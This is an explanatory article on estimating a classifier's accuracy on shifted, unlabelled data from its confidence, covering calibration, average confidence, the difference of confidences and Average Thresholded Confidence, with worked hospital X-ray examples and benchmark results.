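# Predicting out-of-distribution error from model confidence: difference of confidences and Average Thresholded Confidence

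## Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it sorts correctly. Measuring accuracy normally requires labelled test data, which are examples whose correct class has already been recorded. The result holds only for data of the same kind. Accuracy usually drops on data from a different source, sometimes by a lot, and often nobody has labelled the new data. Machine learning researchers have proposed ways to estimate accuracy without those labels, and several of the simplest methods use little more than the model's confidence in its predictions.

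*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an X-ray classifier that a practitioner wants to use at a new hospital. Suppose the model was trained on images from hospital A and classifies 90% of A's held-out images correctly. Hospital B has different scanners and patients. It has thousands of X-rays on file, but no radiologist has time to label them. The practitioner needs to estimate the model's accuracy at B without those labels.

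In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate a fixed model's accuracy on a target distribution (hospital B). They use unlabelled examples from the target and labelled examples from the source distribution (hospital A) that the model did not train on. The error is one minus the accuracy. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of shift, so every estimator relies on some assumption about how the data changed.

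Assuming that the source accuracy carries over gives poor estimates. Guillory and colleagues tried this with twelve image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes. The estimates were off by an average of 23 percentage points on newly collected images and 33 on artificially corrupted ones.

This problem is easily confused with out-of-distribution detection and domain adaptation. Out-of-distribution detection flags individual inputs that look unlike the training data. A model can classify an unusual X-ray correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly, so the number of flagged images is not an error rate. Domain adaptation uses hospital B's unlabelled data to improve the model there, whereas here the model is fixed and hospital B only wants to know how accurate it is. Older work predicts test accuracy from properties of the model and its training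 data, but it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. As Guillory and colleagues point out, such methods give the same estimate for every hospital.

### Confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the X-ray model gives an image scores of 2 for pneumonia, 1 for fluid and 0 for no finding, softmax turns them into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts pneumonia, and its confidence is 0.67, the largest of the three probabilities.

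Nothing in that arithmetic makes 0.67 a true frequency. Whether it is one is a question of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The probability here runs over some particular distribution of data, so a model can be calibrated at hospital A and not at B.

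The calibration gap measures miscalibration over a whole dataset as mean confidence minus accuracy. A model with mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.82 has a gap of 8 points and is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a finer measure that groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions.

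The two can disagree. Take 1,000 predictions. Half have a confidence of about 0.95, and 90% of those are right. The other half have a confidence of about 0.65, and 70% of those are right. Each bin is off by 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05. But mean confidence is 0.80 and so is accuracy, which makes the calibration gap zero, because overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in the other. For estimating overall accuracy it is the gap that matters. The ECE can never be smaller than the size of the gap, so a low ECE on the target would guarantee that mean confidence is close to accuracy, while a high one need not spoil it. (The ECE also depends on how one draws the bins and can be unreliable on small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note.)

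The standard way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the X-ray's scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Pneumonia still has the highest score, so the prediction and the accuracy don't change. One chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on labelled held-out data.

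Temperature scaling works remarkably well for a method with one adjustable number. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, ECE fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea back to a 1958 calibration test by the statistician David Cox, and prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits always leaves the predicted class unchanged. They also note that the method can fail if the model makes no mistakes on the held-out set, perhaps because the set is tiny. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, and every prediction becomes certain.

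A bigger problem for hospital B is that Guo and colleagues assume the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted at hospital A is not guaranteed to calibrate the model's confidence at B.

### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Hospital B might see more elderly patients, but any given image has the same label probabilities as it would at hospital A. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) writes this as p_t(y) ≠ p_s(y) with p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y), where x is the input, y is the label, and s and t stand for source and target.

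The type of shift affects whether a model's confidence stays correct. Suppose a faint shadow shows up in 40% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients. At hospital A, where 10% of patients have pneumonia, a shadow means pneumonia 31% of the time. At hospital B, a chest clinic where half the patients have it, the same shadow means pneumonia 80% of the time, so a model calibrated at A will have the wrong confidence. Under covariate shift, 31% would still be correct. Hospital B can't easily tell which shift it faces, because *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally hard or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

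Under subpopulation shift, the target data contains subtypes of known classes that were absent from the training data. For example, a model that learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels has to recognise huskies.

People use these terms loosely. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which addresses the same estimation problem, describes covariate shift only as a setting in which the set of classes stays the same, which is a much weaker condition. Real shifts also tend to mix the types. Roschewitz and colleagues include a chest X-ray task built from two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, in which the scanners, patient population and disease frequency all differ between the source and target data.

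Shifts can also be synthetic or natural. Synthetic shifts are programmatic alterations, such as blurring an image. They are easy to produce, their severity is adjustable, and the altered data keeps its original labels. Natural shifts come from differences in how the data was collected. Methods that do well on synthetic shifts may fail on natural ones, so it's worth checking which kind was used for a reported result.

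### Test datasets and estimation error

Most experiments in this field take a model trained on ImageNet and test it on an altered or newly collected variant of ImageNet. The descriptions in the table draw on Garg and colleagues, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), and *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025).

| Dataset | What it contains | Kind of shift |
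|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photos with blur, fog, pixelation and other corruptions, 19 types at five severities | Synthetic |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photos, collected by following the original ImageNet procedure closely | Natural, mild |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of objects from the ImageNet classes | Natural |
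| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unaltered photos, selected because a standard network (ResNet-50) gets them wrong | Natural, but chosen to be hard |
| BREEDS | Four tasks built from ImageNet's class hierarchy, with subtypes held back from training | Subpopulation |
| WILDS | Shifts met in practice, in satellite images, tissue slides, wildlife photos, product reviews and online comments | Natural |

ImageNet-A is in a category of its own. The twelve models of Guillory and colleagues lost 87 points of accuracy on it on average.

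To score an estimator, researchers run it on many labeled target datasets with the labels hidden from it. The estimation error, or mean absolute error (MAE), is the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. If the true accuracies on three datasets are 70, 60 and 40, and the estimates are 75, 58 and 55, the errors are 5, 2 and 15 points and the MAE is 7.3. MAE does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Two of these three are too high, which is the dangerous kind of error for a hospital.

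### Before the confidence methods

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, estimated accuracy from the distance between datasets rather than from confidence. They reasoned that a model should do worse the further the target data lies from its training data. To learn this relationship they needed many labelled target datasets, so they made them. For one experiment they took labelled photos from COCO, a large image collection, pasted the objects onto random backgrounds, and applied three random transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. Repeating this produced 1,600 datasets, all with known labels. A similar method produced 3,000 datasets of handwritten digits.

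For each dataset they computed the Fréchet distance to the training data. This compares two clouds of feature vectors (here the activations in the network's second-to-last layer) by their means μ and covariances Σ:

FD = ‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σₛ + Σₜ − 2(ΣₛΣₜ)^½)

Distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91, so accuracy generally fell as distance rose. Deng and Zheng then fitted regressions to predict accuracy on real datasets. A neural network that took the distance, means and covariances as inputs did well on digits. It predicted 27.5% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the true accuracy was 25.5%. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, the predicted and true accuracies were both 64.1%.

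A straight line fitted to the distance alone did worse. On Caltech, another photo collection, it predicted an accuracy of 79.8%, but the true accuracy was 93.4%. Caltech shows objects against plain backgrounds, which makes it very different from COCO but also very easy, so a larger distance doesn't always mean lower accuracy. The method also depends on the synthetic datasets resembling the real shift, as Deng and Zheng acknowledge. Guillory and colleagues later found that regressions on such distances, when fitted to synthetic shifts, predicted accuracy on natural shifts no better than average confidence did.

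Deng and Zheng also tried a cruder method that counts a prediction as correct whenever its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. On the natural photos, a threshold of 0.7 gave a root-mean-square error of 1.5 points, lower than their neural network's 3.0. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the error to 7.0, and on digits the error was at least 18 points at every threshold they tried. They saw no way to choose a good threshold without target labels and left the question open.

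A more general reason to distrust confidence came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, they calibrated models on source data and tested them on data increasingly different from it. For ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photos, they used 80 corrupted versions of the test images (16 corruptions at five intensities). As the corruption grew, accuracy fell and calibration got worse with every method they tried. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049, but the ECE was still 0.18 or more on the worst quarter of the corrupted sets. If a model is overconfident in every bin, an ECE of 0.18 means that its mean confidence overstates its accuracy by 18 points. Averaging ten separately trained networks worked better, with an upper quartile of 0.11. On a dataset of advertising clicks with scrambled features,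 temperature scaling gave a higher median ECE than the unscaled model (0.113 against 0.097).

Later work qualifies this. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsens more slowly under shift in some newer architectures, such as the Vision Transformer. Hekler and colleagues found that more recent networks, including ConvNeXt and EVA, are underconfident on source data. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, as it did in older models, but in these networks the rise first offsets the underconfidence, so their ECE was lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet. Temperature scaling can then increase calibration error under shift, because it removes the underconfidence that would have offset this rise. At the highest corruption severity, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034.

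A hospital may not benefit from the newer behaviour. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and another recent network, BEiT, on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error again rose along with classification error.

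## Average confidence and the difference of confidences

Average confidence (AC) estimates a model's accuracy as the mean of its confidences on the target data. If hospital B runs the model on its unlabelled X-rays and the mean confidence is 0.86, the estimated accuracy is 86%. AC has no parameters to fit and needs no data from hospital A.

AC works if the model is calibrated at B, because its mean confidence there then equals its accuracy. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues proved in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2024) that AC is then unbiased (right on average over random samples) and converges to the true accuracy as the sample grows.

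Full calibration is more than AC needs, though. Write conf_T and acc_T for mean confidence and accuracy on the target. Then

AC − acc_T = conf_T − acc_T = calibration gap on the target.

This holds for any model and any shift because it follows from the definitions. AC is exactly right when the target gap is zero, which can happen without full calibration. Otherwise its error equals the gap, and AC overestimates the accuracy of an overconfident model.

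Collecting more X-rays won't correct this error. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of their mean over 5,000 images is at most 0.7 percentage points. If AC is off by 10 percentage points on a sample that size, nearly all of the error comes from miscalibration.

A hospital also cannot calibrate the model once and then rely on AC indefinitely. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which uses the same averaging to monitor safety classifiers, notes that a calibration fitted on one period's labelled data may not hold after the incoming data changes. With two classes, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so AC never estimates accuracy below 50%, even when the model's true accuracy is lower.

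In practice, AC usually overestimates accuracy. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, argue that the overestimate is closely related to how much the proportions of predicted classes differ from those of the true classes. If a radar detector starts labeling background echoes as targets with high confidence, its mean confidence may hardly change even though many of its predictions are now wrong.

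### Subtracting the source gap

Hospital A has labelled images, so it can measure how overconfident the model is there. The difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, makes use of this. Its simplest version takes the fall in mean confidence between source and target as the fall in accuracy:

estimated acc_T = acc_S − (conf_S − conf_T).

Suppose the model is 90% accurate at A with a mean confidence of 0.94, and its mean confidence at B is 0.86. Mean confidence is 8 points lower at B, so DoC estimates 82% accuracy there, while AC estimates 86%.

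To find DoC's error, subtract the true target accuracy and regroup:

DoC estimate − acc_T = (conf_T − acc_T) − (conf_S − acc_S) = target gap − source gap.

So DoC is right when the model is as overconfident at B as at A. In the example, the model is overconfident by 4 points at A. If its true accuracy at B is 82%, it is also overconfident by 4 points there, and DoC has no error. If its true accuracy at B is 74%, it is overconfident by 12 points, and DoC's estimate is 8 points too high.

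Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, write DoC in an equivalent form that makes the assumption easier to see. They subtract the source gap from each confidence and average the results. With a gap of 4 points, a confidence of 0.97 becomes 0.93 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.56. Every image gets the same correction, regardless of which hospital it comes from or how strange it looks.

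That correction can make the estimate worse. For a model that is overconfident on the source, DoC does worse than AC whenever the target gap is less than half the source gap. DoC can also do worse for a model that is underconfident on the source. If the gap is −5 points on the source and +3 on the target, AC is off by 3 points and DoC by 8. Hekler and colleagues found underconfidence on source data in recent networks such as ConvNeXt, so AC may be better for those networks under a mild shift.

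A change in the class mix can also break the constant-gap condition. Suppose the model has a mean confidence of 0.95 on healthy patients and is right 97% of the time, while on pneumonia patients its mean confidence is 0.85 and it is right only 60% of the time. At hospital A, where 10% of patients have pneumonia, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by only 0.7 points. At a chest clinic where half do, mean confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 78.5%, a gap of 11.5 points. DoC then overestimates accuracy by nearly 11 points, even though the images within each class are of the same kind as before. Li and colleagues similarly object to correcting all classes by the same amount, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident in the common classes and underconfident in the rare ones.

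Temperature scaling on source data makes part of the same correction as DoC, because it usually brings the source gap close to zero. Garg and colleagues ran both estimators before and after scaling. The table gives the estimation errors in percentage points. The vision models are DenseNets, and the review classifier is DistilBERT, a small language model.

| Target data | AC, unscaled | AC, scaled | DoC, unscaled | DoC, scaled |
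|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 23.6 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 10.1 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 33.5 | 12.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews (WILDS) | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

After scaling, AC and DoC are almost the same on ImageNet and the reviews, as expected when there is little source gap left to subtract. On the satellite images, however, their errors differ by 8 points. Since AC and DoC always differ by exactly the source gap, that gap must still have averaged at least 8 points after scaling. This can happen because temperature scaling maximizes the likelihood of the labels, which doesn't guarantee that mean confidence matches accuracy. The source gap is therefore worth checking even for a calibrated model.

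Scaling also helped DoC, cutting its error on ImageNet's corruptions from 13.6 points to 7.9. DoC cancels out constant overconfidence even without scaling, so scaling must have made the gap between confidence and accuracy change less under the shift.

### Fitting a line to labelled shifts

In its simplest form, DoC assumes that accuracy falls by one point for every one-point fall in confidence. If some other shifted datasets have labels, one can use them to measure the relationship instead. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) reported doing this for text two years before Guillory and colleagues named DoC.

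In one study, researchers collected reviews from 23 domains (21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and IMDB) and trained a model on each to tell positive reviews from negative ones. To predict how much accuracy a model would lose on a new domain, they measured its fall in confidence and its fall in accuracy on the other domains and fitted a straight line. Predictions from the line were off by 2.9 points on average, or 2.7 with temperature scaling, compared with 5.2 for always guessing the average drop. They reported that three labelled domains were enough for acceptable predictions.

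A different measure did better in that first test. Elsahar and Gallé trained a second classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews by the model's internal features, and used its success rate as a measure of distance. A line fitted to this distance predicted the accuracy drop with an error of 2.2 points. They then tagged the start of every review as source or target, which makes the two sets trivial to tell apart but has no bearing on whether a review is positive. On the tagged data, the distance measure's error rose to 4.6 points, slightly worse than the 4.4 from guessing the average drop, while the confidence measures stayed at 2.8 to 2.9. On part-of-speech tagging, where accuracy drops varied little, confidence barely improved on guessing the average, and with temperature scaling it did slightly worse.

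Guillory and colleagues fitted a separate line for each image classifier:

fall in accuracy = a × (fall in mean confidence) + b.

They fitted a and b by least squares on labeled datasets. For a new dataset, one computes the fall in confidence, uses the line to predict the fall in accuracy, and subtracts that from the source accuracy. If a is 1.5 and b is zero, hospital B's 8-point fall in confidence gives a predicted 12-point fall in accuracy, so the estimated accuracy is 78%.

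The error identity shows what the line adds. Rearranged, it says that the fall in accuracy equals the fall in confidence plus the growth of the gap. So the fitted estimate is exact when

target gap − source gap = (a − 1) × (fall in mean confidence) + b.

With a = 1 and b = 0, this is the constant-gap condition again. With a = 1.5, the line fits a gap that grows by half a point for every point of confidence lost. The line can therefore predict accuracy even when overconfidence grows, as long as confidence also falls and the ratio of accuracy lost to confidence lost is the same as on the labelled shifts. If accuracy drops but confidence barely moves, the predicted drop stays close to b, however large the actual drop is.

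The labelled shifts can be synthetic, such as blurred or noisy copies of hospital A's own X-rays. Garg and colleagues object that picking simulated shifts with the right relationship requires knowing in advance how the data will change. In their tests on BREEDS, a line fitted on familiar subtypes still gave large errors on new ones.

Guillory and colleagues also tried entropy in place of confidence. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the class probabilities, is higher when the probability is more spread out. The X-ray prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 has an entropy of 0.83 (with natural logarithms). A prediction of 0.67, 0.33 and 0 has the same confidence but an entropy of 0.63. This variant, the difference of average entropy (DoE), always needs a fitted line because entropy isn't on the same scale as accuracy.

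Comparing source and target is also harder when the target contains only some of the source classes. ImageNet-R has 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and if those are easy ones, source accuracy over all 1,000 is the wrong starting point. Guillory and colleagues therefore kept only the source images from the shared classes, and took confidence as the largest probability among those classes. To do the same, a practitioner has to know which classes the target contains, and can't learn that from unlabelled data alone.

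### Signs and names in the papers

Anyone implementing DoC from the papers should check the signs. Written in terms of error, the correct formula is

estimated target error = source error + source mean confidence − target mean confidence.

For hospital B this gives 10 + 94 − 86 = 18%. Garg and colleagues print the two confidences in the opposite order, which would give 10 + 86 − 94 = 2% and make the estimated error fall as the model becomes less confident. They also print AC's error estimate as mean confidence instead of one minus mean confidence. These look like mistakes only in the write-up, since the reversed formula could not have produced estimation errors as small as the ones they report. Zang and colleagues print the AC formula correctly.

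Similar sign errors appear elsewhere. Guillory and colleagues define the accuracy gap as source accuracy minus target accuracy, but describe adding it to the source accuracy instead of subtracting it. Elsahar and Gallé define the drop in performance as source error minus target error, which is negative when the model gets worse, but they plot the drops as positive numbers.

The name "DoC" refers to different versions of the method in different papers. Guillory and colleagues use it for the version with a fitted line and call the version without regression "DoC-Feat". Garg and colleagues use "DoC" for the version without regression, which is also a baseline in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*.

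### Tests on ImageNet

Guillory and colleagues tested the estimators on twelve ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG-19, several sizes of ResNet, and three models trained to resist corruption. They fitted the lines on eleven kinds of corruption, covering noise, weather effects, and digital alterations such as pixelation. They held out eight other kinds, mostly blurs, for testing.

The main test used six natural shifts: three versions of ImageNet-V2, plus ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which consists of video images from 30 classes. No natural shifts were used to fit any of the methods.

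The table gives mean estimation errors in percentage points. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) here means the distance between the average feature vectors of the two datasets. The domain classifier is similar to Elsahar and Gallé's.

| Method | Fitted line | Natural shifts | Held-out corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop in accuracy | No | 23 | 33 |
| AC | No | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| DoC without regression | No | 7.2 | 4.3 |
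| DoC with regression | Yes | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| DoE (entropy) | Yes | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Fréchet distance | Yes | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| MMD | Yes | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| Domain classifier | Yes | 20.7 | 4.2 |

(The paper's main text gives 9.2 for AC on natural shifts and its supplement gives 8.7. The difference doesn't change the ranking.)

DoC with regression had a little over half of AC's error on natural shifts. The advantage of DoC without regression is less certain, because its error range (7.2 ± 1.6) overlaps AC's (9.2 ± 1.9).

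By the two error identities, AC's error of 9.2 points is the average size of the gap on the natural shifts, and the 7.2-point error of DoC without regression is the average change in the gap from source to target. Subtracting the source gap therefore reduced the error by only 2 points. Most of the miscalibration behind AC's error appeared with the shift, so measuring calibration on ImageNet could not have revealed it.

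On the held-out corruptions, Fréchet distance did as well as DoC, and the domain classifier came close. On natural shifts, the domain classifier was off by 21 points, hardly better than assuming no drop. A line relating distance to accuracy on noise and fog seems to predict accuracy on blur but not on sketches. So testing on corruptions alone can't show whether a method will work on natural shifts, and good results on ImageNet-C are weak evidence that it will work for a hospital whose shift comes from new scanners and new patients.

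The results also depend somewhat on which corruptions are used for fitting. When Guillory and colleagues swapped the two groups and fitted on the blurs, DoC's error on natural shifts rose from 5.0 to 6.6 points, and DoE's rose to 9.6, about the same as AC's.

The errors behind these averages also vary widely between datasets. AC's error was within 5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and the easiest version of ImageNet-V2, but much larger on the drawings and renditions of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. DoC roughly halved the error on each dataset, but its error on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was still larger than AC's on the first two datasets.

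A single 101-layer ResNet with DoC predicted its own accuracy better than an ensemble of five ResNets did using average confidence, although the ensemble takes more computation. This is a good result for DoC because ensembles held up best under shift in the study by Ovadia and colleagues. Applying DoC to the ensembles also improved their estimates.

### Where the estimates failed

All the methods did badly on the deliberately hard photos of ImageNet-A. AC was off by 47.6 points, and DoC without regression was nearly the same, at 47.4. DoC with a line fitted on corruptions was off by 38.9 points. Fitting the line on the natural shifts instead reduced the error to 29.3 points, the best result of any method. The distance methods all did worse than AC. One measure based on the domain classifier had an average error of 111 points, which is possible only because a fitted line can predict an accuracy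 below 0% or above 100%.

One can work out roughly why the choice of fitting data mattered so much. Guillory and colleagues do not report how far mean confidence fell, but it can be estimated from their other averages. If DoC without regression overestimated accuracy throughout, the fall in confidence is the fall in accuracy minus DoC's error. In their plots, the confidence methods were too optimistic in nearly every case on natural shifts, so the assumption is reasonable there, though less certain for the corruptions. The last two columns below come from this rough calculation, not from the paper.

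| Shift | Fall in accuracy | Error of DoC without regression | Implied fall in confidence | Accuracy lost per point of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions used for fitting | 32.0 | 5.8 | 26.2 | 1.22 |
| Held-out corruptions | 32.8 | 4.3 | 28.5 | 1.15 |
| Natural shifts | 23.4 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 1.44 |
| ImageNet-A | 86.5 | 47.4 | 39.1 | 2.21 |

Confidence fell by about 39 points on ImageNet-A, but accuracy fell more than twice as far. A line with a slope of 1.22 predicts a 48-point fall in accuracy, which gives a prediction error of about 39 points. With a slope of 1.44, the error is about 30 points. Both are close to the errors that Guillory and colleagues measured.

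The same calculation suggests that a line fitted to natural shifts should be too steep for corruptions, and it was. On the held-out corruptions, DoC fitted on natural shifts was off by 9.6 points, worse than AC and more than twice the error of DoC without fitting. So regression helps only if the labelled shifts resemble the new one in how much accuracy changes per point of confidence. There is no direct way to check this without labels from hospital B.

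ImageNet-A is an extreme case because its makers selected photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so that model's accuracy on them is zero however confident it is. Data in ordinary use, such as a hospital's X-rays, isn't selected this way. Errors of 30 to 50 points therefore don't indicate how large the errors would be in ordinary use, but they show how far confidence and accuracy can differ on unaltered photographs.

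DoC gave much smaller gains for models trained with AugMix, a technique that mixes altered versions of each image into the training data to make a model more robust. For one model trained with both AugMix and a similar technique, DeepAugment, it did no better than AC. Guillory and colleagues suspect that their choice of source data caused this. They measured the fall in confidence from clean images, but these models had trained on altered ones too, so the measured differences were probably inaccurate. Many current training recipes alter images heavily, and for models trained that way it would be safer to fit the line on changes that were not part of the training.

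DoC with regression was also less accurate than AC on two of the eight held-out corruptions, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Guillory and colleagues leave the reason open, but the identities narrow it down a little. The fitted line lowers AC's estimate by an amount that depends on the source gap and the fall in confidence, and this increases the error only when the true target gap is less than half that amount. The models were probably less overconfident on these blurs than the line predicted from the noise and weather effects.

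## Average Thresholded Confidence: the algorithm and its first tests

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy as the share of target examples whose confidence is above a threshold. Deng and Zheng's fixed-threshold method used the same count but gave no rule for choosing the threshold. Garg and colleagues proposed setting it on the source data so that the share of examples with confidence below it equals the model's error rate there.

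AC and DoC average the confidences, so an image with confidence 0.99 adds more to the estimate than one with 0.80. ATC instead counts each image as either right or wrong. With a threshold of 0.75, images at 0.99 and 0.80 each count as one correct prediction, and an image at 0.74 counts as a mistake.

### The algorithm

ATC needs a trained model, labelled source examples that the model did not train on, unlabelled target examples, and a score that rises with the model's certainty. Garg and colleagues tested two scores, maximum confidence and negative entropy. Negative entropy is zero for a completely certain prediction and below zero for any other.

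1. Run the model on the held-out source examples and record each score.
2. Compute the model's error rate on those examples from their labels.
3. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source scores below t equals that error rate.
4. Run the model on the target examples and record their scores.
5. Report the share of target scores at or above t as the estimated accuracy.

In symbols, with s(x) for the score of input x,

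P_S(s(x) < t) = error_S, and estimated acc_T = P_T(s(x) ≥ t).

Step 3 uses the number of mistakes on the source data but not which predictions were mistaken. Hospital A could therefore set the threshold from a list of scores and a known error rate. Hospital B then needs only the model and t, not A's images. Unlike the regression version of DoC, the method requires no labelled shifts.

### A worked example

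Suppose hospital A has ten labelled X-rays, on which the model's confidences are

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60.

The predictions at 0.88 and 0.70 are wrong, so accuracy is 80% and the error rate is 20%. Two of the ten scores must therefore lie below the threshold. The two lowest scores are 0.60 and 0.70, and the next is 0.80, so the threshold is set at the midpoint between 0.70 and 0.80, which is 0.75.

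Hospital B has ten unlabelled X-rays, with confidences

0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.89, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.52.

Their mean is 0.785, so AC estimates 78.5% accuracy. Mean confidence at A was 0.857, which is 7.2 points higher, so DoC estimates 80 − 7.2 = 72.8%. Six of the ten scores are above 0.75, so ATC estimates 60%.

Which estimate is best depends on labels that hospital B doesn't have. The table gives two possibilities, one in which the model made four mistakes and one in which it made seven. A *false correct* is a wrong prediction that ATC counts as right, and a *false incorrect* is a right prediction that ATC counts as wrong.

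| Confidence | ATC counts it as | If the model made four mistakes | If the model made seven mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.96 | Right | Right | Wrong (false correct) |
| 0.92 | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.89 | Right | Right | Wrong (false correct) |
| 0.84 | Right | Wrong (false correct) | Wrong (false correct) |
| 0.78 | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.72 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
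| 0.66 | Wrong | Right (false incorrect) | Wrong |
| 0.58 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.52 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **True accuracy** | | **60%** | **30%** |

With four mistakes, ATC is exact, while DoC is 12.8 points too high and AC is 18.5 points too high. With seven mistakes, ATC is too high by 30 points, DoC by 42.8 and AC by 48.5. The confidences are the same in both cases, so no estimator that uses only the confidences could be right in both.

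### Where exactly the threshold goes

Any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.80 leaves two of hospital A's images below it. With so few images, the choice within that range affects the estimate for hospital B, because two of its scores (0.72 and 0.78) fall there. In *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) allow only thresholds that occur among the source scores. This makes the threshold 0.80 and the estimate for hospital B 50%.

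The Python code for ATC, in the copy published as *ATC helper*, gives yet another estimate for hospital B, 70%. The program goes through the sorted source scores from the lowest up and finds the point where the number of wrong predictions above it is closest to the number of right predictions below it. On hospital A's data, that point comes just after 0.70, and the program returns 0.70 as the threshold. It then counts every score equal to or above the threshold as correct, so a score of 0.70 counts as correct even though it was below the dividing point in the search.

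These differences come from a single source image, so with thousands of labelled images they hardly matter. An edge case in the code is more serious. If the model makes no mistakes on the source data, the search never moves from its starting value and returns a threshold of zero. With maximum confidence as the score, every target image scores above zero and the program reports 100% accuracy on any dataset. With negative entropy, which is never above zero, it reports close to 0%. Anyone using a small or easy source set should check for this before trusting the output.

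ATC needs negative entropy as its score, but the official instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, compute the scores with a function called "get_entropy". Anyone who writes their own version and leaves out the minus sign will count the least certain predictions as correct.

### The error identity

ATC's estimate is the share of target examples above the threshold. Some of those predictions are right and some are wrong:

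estimated acc_T = P_T(above, right) + P_T(above, wrong).

The right predictions can also lie on either side of the threshold:

acc_T = P_T(above, right) + P_T(below, right).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

estimated acc_T − acc_T = P_T(above, wrong) − P_T(below, right) = rate of false corrects − rate of false incorrects.

ATC's accuracy estimate is exact when false corrects and false incorrects are equally common on the target, even if it misjudges individual predictions. In the case with four mistakes, it misjudges two of the ten images, at confidences 0.84 and 0.66, and the two errors cancel. In the case with seven mistakes, there are three false corrects and no false incorrects, so ATC overestimates accuracy by 30 points.

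The identity also holds on the source data, where the threshold makes the estimate equal the accuracy, so the two rates are equal there. In the example, hospital A has one false correct (0.88) and one false incorrect (0.60). ATC assumes that the rates remain equal after the shift.

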